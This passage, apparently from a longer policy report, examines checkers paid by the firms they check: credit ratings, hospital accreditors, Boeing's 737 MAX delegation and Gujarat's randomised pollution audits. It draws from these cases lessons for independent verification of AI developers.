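A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and AAA is the top grade. Before the 1970s, the agencies earned their money from investors' subscriptions. *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, by Varma, quotes an estimate that about 90% of their revenue later came from issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. In a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said this was "like one of the parties in court paying the judge's salary".

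Meanwhile, regulators had made ratings hard to do without. In the 1930s they began to limit banks to bonds that the rating manuals treated as sound. State insurance regulators and then federal pension rules imposed similar limits, according to Competition Policy International. In 1975 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings. To do this, it created a category of recognised agencies, which immediately included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. When deciding whether to recognise an agency, the SEC mainly considered whether the market used its ratings and didn't test whether they were accurate.

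The law professor Frank Partnoy calls the result a "regulatory license". On his view, issuers pay for a good rating because it lets banks, insurers and funds buy their debt, even if it tells those investors nothing new. US bank capital rules in the years before the financial crisis show how this worked. A bank generally needed capital equal to 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk. For $100 million of assets, the calculation was:

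- ordinary home mortgages, with a 50% weight: $4 million of capital
- a security backed by such mortgages and rated AAA or AA, with a 20% weight: $1.6 million
- a similar security rated BBB, with a 100% weight: $8 million.

A bank that swapped its mortgages for top-rated securities backed by similar loans could cut the capital it had to hold against them by 60%. The rating was therefore valuable to the issuer whether or not anyone believed it was accurate.

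Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2006 it gave its top rating, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities, according to the commission's chairman, cited in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). The commission's final report found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA that year were later downgraded, which would be about 7,500. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

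Issuers could also shop for the agency that gave the best rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counted 36,346 downgrades of complex securities by Moody's in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. Among the securities it examined for signs of shopping, those rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded. This suggests shopping but doesn't prove it, since issuers may have had other reasons for using one agency.

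A security could be downgraded without losing money. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, which was modest for such a severe crash. But investors had expected AAA debt to lose less than 0.05%, and many had borrowed heavily against it or had to sell when it lost its rating.

Some people blame the crisis on issuers paying the rating agencies and want somebody else to choose and pay them, while others blame the rules that required ratings and want regulators to stop using them. Congress tried both remedies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to find its rules that relied on credit ratings and replace those references with its own standard of creditworthiness. If no rule required a rating, issuers would have less reason to buy one that investors didn't trust.

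| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may hold | Those in the top four rating grades | Those whose issuer the bank judges able to repay in full and on time |
| What money market funds may buy | Debt with a high short-term rating | Debt that the fund's board judges to carry minimal credit risk |
| How much capital a bank needs for mortgage securities | It depended on the rating | It depends on a formula that uses the type of loan, the share in arrears and how much loss other investors absorb first |

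The first two replacements rely on the investor's own judgement, which examiners can review later. The formula uses facts that anyone can check, but it ignores differences between loans that a good analyst would notice. For loans to foreign governments, bank regulators replaced one outside rating with another, the country risk classification from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

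Bradshaw finds in a law review note that regulators still rely substantially on ratings. One reason is that section 939A applies only to federal agencies. State insurance regulators still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements, although after the crisis their association itself chose and hired an investment firm, PIMCO, to estimate losses on mortgage securities.

A plan to stop issuers from choosing their own rating agencies failed. Congress told the SEC to look for an alternative, such as an independent board that would assign agencies to issuers. The board would have needed a benchmark to tell good agencies from bad ones, and nobody could agree on one. Any benchmark might also have led agencies to adjust their methods to score well on it, and so to all make the same mistakes.

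### Hospital accreditation

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can show this through an inspection by a state agency or through accreditation by a private body that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has approved. Medicare deems accredited hospitals to comply. In fiscal year 2021, 82% of Medicare hospitals used this deemed compliance, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

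The hospital normally pays the accreditor. Some accreditors also sell consulting, including mock inspections, to the hospitals they accredit. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the agency reviews each accreditor's standards, procedures and finances before approving it for up to six years.

Until 2020, CMS also measured how much accreditors missed:

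1. An accreditor carried out a full inspection of a hospital.
2. For a sample of hospitals, state inspectors carried out their own full inspection within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor had found.
3. CMS looked at every serious deficiency the state inspectors reported, meaning one that substantially limited the hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangered patients.
4. If the accreditor had reported nothing comparable, CMS counted the deficiency as missed.

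The disparity rate is the share of re-inspections that found at least one serious deficiency the original inspection had missed. For hospitals it was 42% in fiscal year 2019 (42 of 99) and 45% in 2020 (18 of 40). These are the latest figures, because CMS suspended the re-inspections in March 2020 at the start of the pandemic and has not resumed them in that form.

The rate depends partly on how many facilities have serious deficiencies. The last column of this table, for fiscal year 2019, leaves out facilities where the state found none.

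| Facility | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, as a share of those with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

When state inspectors found a serious deficiency, accreditors of hospitals and of home health agencies were equally likely to have missed one. Home health accreditors still score five times better on the disparity rate, mainly because home health agencies have fewer serious deficiencies to miss. For example, Medicare's inspections of these agencies don't cover buildings, because the agencies treat patients at home.

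These figures probably exaggerate the accreditors' failings. Some problems may have arisen after the accreditor left. An accreditor that found four of five serious deficiencies gets no credit for the four. CMS also doesn't count problems that the accreditor found and the state missed. Even two teams of state inspectors would sometimes disagree. A 2018 *BMJ* study by Lam and colleagues found little difference in death rates between accredited hospitals and those that states inspected. Accreditation may therefore be no worse than state inspection, even though it misses many problems.

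Accreditors scored very well on CMS's other measures, but CMS later recognised that these were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors inspected. From 2017 to 2019, for example, accreditors scored between 94% and 97% for telling facilities their results on time. Without the re-inspections, CMS might have had little idea how much accreditors missed.

If the state found a serious deficiency when it re-inspected a hospital, CMS withdrew the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until the hospital fixed the problem. CMS could therefore stop relying on one hospital's certificate without closing down the accreditor.

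In June 2026 CMS issued a rule, effective June 2027, to strengthen its oversight of accreditors. CMS (2026) says that some accreditors had told facilities about surprise inspections in advance, and that some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over safety. The rule limits the consulting that accreditors can sell to facilities they accredit, and bars accreditors' staff from inspecting a facility in which they or close relatives have an interest. Government inspectors will also accompany accreditors to watch them work. Accreditors that perform badly will have to publish improvement plans.

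Watching an inspection shows whether the accreditor's staff know how to inspect, but it is weaker evidence of how careful they are when nobody is watching. The old re-inspections could measure that because they took place after the original inspections.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design better. The FAA therefore lets a large manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees to approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf. The FAA decides which approvals to delegate and supervises the unit. Boeing pays the people in its unit, who normally expect to keep working there.

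The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. In one of the committee's examples, according to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf raised a concern inside the company in 2016 but didn't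 tell the agency.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without submitting certification documents about the change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew, but key certification engineers did not. An approval based on the earlier version was little evidence about the software that airlines received.

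Delegation was only part of the problem, since more public inspectors wouldn't have helped if their managers had ignored them. The committee also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

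Democratic staff wrote the House report, and not every official review was as harsh. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegation was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. If so, the aircraft met the rules and still wasn't safe, much as Larkfield could pass an audit with its power-grid threshold.

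Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed how it works:

- The FAA must approve each person in a manufacturer's unit, and must give them advisers at the agency.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can act on the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature.
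- Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face penalties, and manufacturers' employees gain protection as whistleblowers.

An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, making retaliation harder. But Boeing remained the employer, so the panel still saw opportunities for retaliation in decisions on pay and layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors alternating weeks. A manager could now compare the two to see whether Boeing had become more lenient.

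### The experiment in Gujarat

Nobody can be sure how the checkers in the three American cases would have behaved under a different arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test this directly in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories had needed an annual audit from a private firm, which measured their pollution in three seasons of the year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements, even though the regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and could disqualify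 any who filed false reports.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
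3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned more.

To set the pay in the second year, the researchers calculated a score for each auditor. For each pollutant they used:

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

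The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. If the standard deviation was 100 and an auditor reported 120 where the college found 150, the gap was −0.3 standard deviations. The researchers averaged the gaps for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

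Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. For 73% of factories, auditors reported readings just below the limit, where a false reading is unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. They also reduced the factories' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories that were far over them. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants that were still under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the effect of the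 most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories had a reason to respond, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

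The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues explain why the parts may depend on one another. If factories chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with repeat readings. Without repeat readings, an assigned auditor could take a bribe or keep the fee and skip the work. And if the fee were too low, honest auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its regular system in 2015.

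### Product safety laboratories and other successes

Supporters of private checking can point out that these cases drew attention because something had gone wrong. Their best counterexample is product safety laboratories. US workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised private laboratory, such as Underwriters Laboratories. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, yet millions of people use approved products every day without thinking about who tested them.

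The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised these laboratories since 1988. OSHA approves each laboratory only for particular test standards, requires it to be independent of the manufacturers and audits it regularly. The laboratories also visit factories to check that the products on sale match the sample they tested.

In 2008, after a series of toy recalls over lead paint, Congress required independent testing of children's products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 172 toy recalls that fiscal year, 19 of them over lead, and 31 in 2013, none over lead. The drop can't be attributed to testing alone, because the same law set much stricter limits on lead, and manufacturers were already trying to avoid another scandal.

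Manufacturers can also deceive testing laboratories. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had used improper means to get its circuit breakers approved by Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested what the company showed it. By then the breakers were in millions of American homes.

The other private checkers have also had successes. The FAA replied to the House report that its certification processes have "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Accidents on US passenger airlines killed only one passenger between March 2009 and the end of 2018, a period when the FAA already relied heavily on delegation. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers give investors strong and useful signals. This argument is more convincing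 for ordinary company bonds, where the agencies had decades of defaults to learn from, than for the new kinds of mortgage security they rated before the crisis. Regulators were too confident in the ratings of those new securities because the agencies had a long record of rating company bonds.

### Who paid the checker, and who checked again

| Case | Who chose and paid the checker | What the public body checked again | Result |
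|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | The issuer | Almost nothing | 83% of Moody's top ratings from 2006 later fell |
| Hospitals | The hospital | About 7% of inspections in 2019 | Accreditors missed a serious deficiency at 42% of hospitals |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, as employer | Whatever the FAA didn't delegate | Two crashes |
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | Very little | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
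| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers chose, and a common pool paid | 20% of readings | About 5% did |
| Electrical laboratories | The manufacturer | The laboratories themselves | No comparable figure |

Electrical testing laboratories have lasted a long time even though they are paid by the companies whose products they check, so payment by the company doesn't always make a check unreliable. It seems to do most harm when the checker has to use a lot of judgement and nobody repeats the work. Any competitor that tested the same kettle could expose a laboratory that had passed a dangerous one, but a rating agency that was too generous could defend its rating for years as a difference of opinion.

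Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings that support this. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

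Changing how rating agencies are paid isn't enough if the company being rated still chooses the agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main credit rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, so that they would be paid whatever the rating. But an issuer could still go to a more generous agency next time. AI developers likewise choose their own checkers under California's SB 813 and the White House accord.

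### Where AI differs

Gujarat's repeat readings worked because both teams measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no shared measure yet, so if a second team found the model more dangerous than Larkfield's verifier had, the verifier could argue that the second team had used a different test.

This makes leniency harder to punish. Suppose a verifier earns an extra $1 million by being lenient, and a public body repeats 20% of its assessments. If a repeat always exposed leniency, a penalty above $5 million would make leniency unprofitable. If a repeat exposed it only 30% of the time, the penalty would have to be nearly $17 million, more than many small evaluators could pay. A public body could begin by repeating measurements that two teams can make in the same way, such as whether a filter blocks a fixed set of requests.

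The small number of frontier developers causes different problems. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. If only three verifiers were qualified to assess ten developers, random assignment would give Larkfield a one-in-three chance of getting the same verifier two years in a row. Each verifier would soon know every developer well, and could be badly hurt if one stopped buying its other services.

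Small numbers also make verifiers harder to judge. With 99 re-inspected hospitals, the 42% disparity rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If verifiers missed something serious at four of ten developers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. But with so few developers, a public body wouldn't need to sample. It could repeat part of every assessment and study each mistake in detail, which CMS couldn't do for thousands of hospitals.

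AI products also change much faster. CMS assumed that a serious deficiency its inspectors found had existed up to 60 days earlier. That is reasonable for a faulty fire door, but an AI developer might replace a model or change its safeguards several times in that period. Boeing's changes to MCAS show that an approval can become outdated before a product goes on sale.

Software is easier to re-inspect than a hospital because a developer can keep an exact copy of what the verifier tested, and a second team could examine that copy months later. The copy would have to include the filters, instructions and connected tools, since a change to any of them can make the same model more dangerous. The second team would also need to compare the copy with the version customers were using, as laboratories do when they visit a factory.
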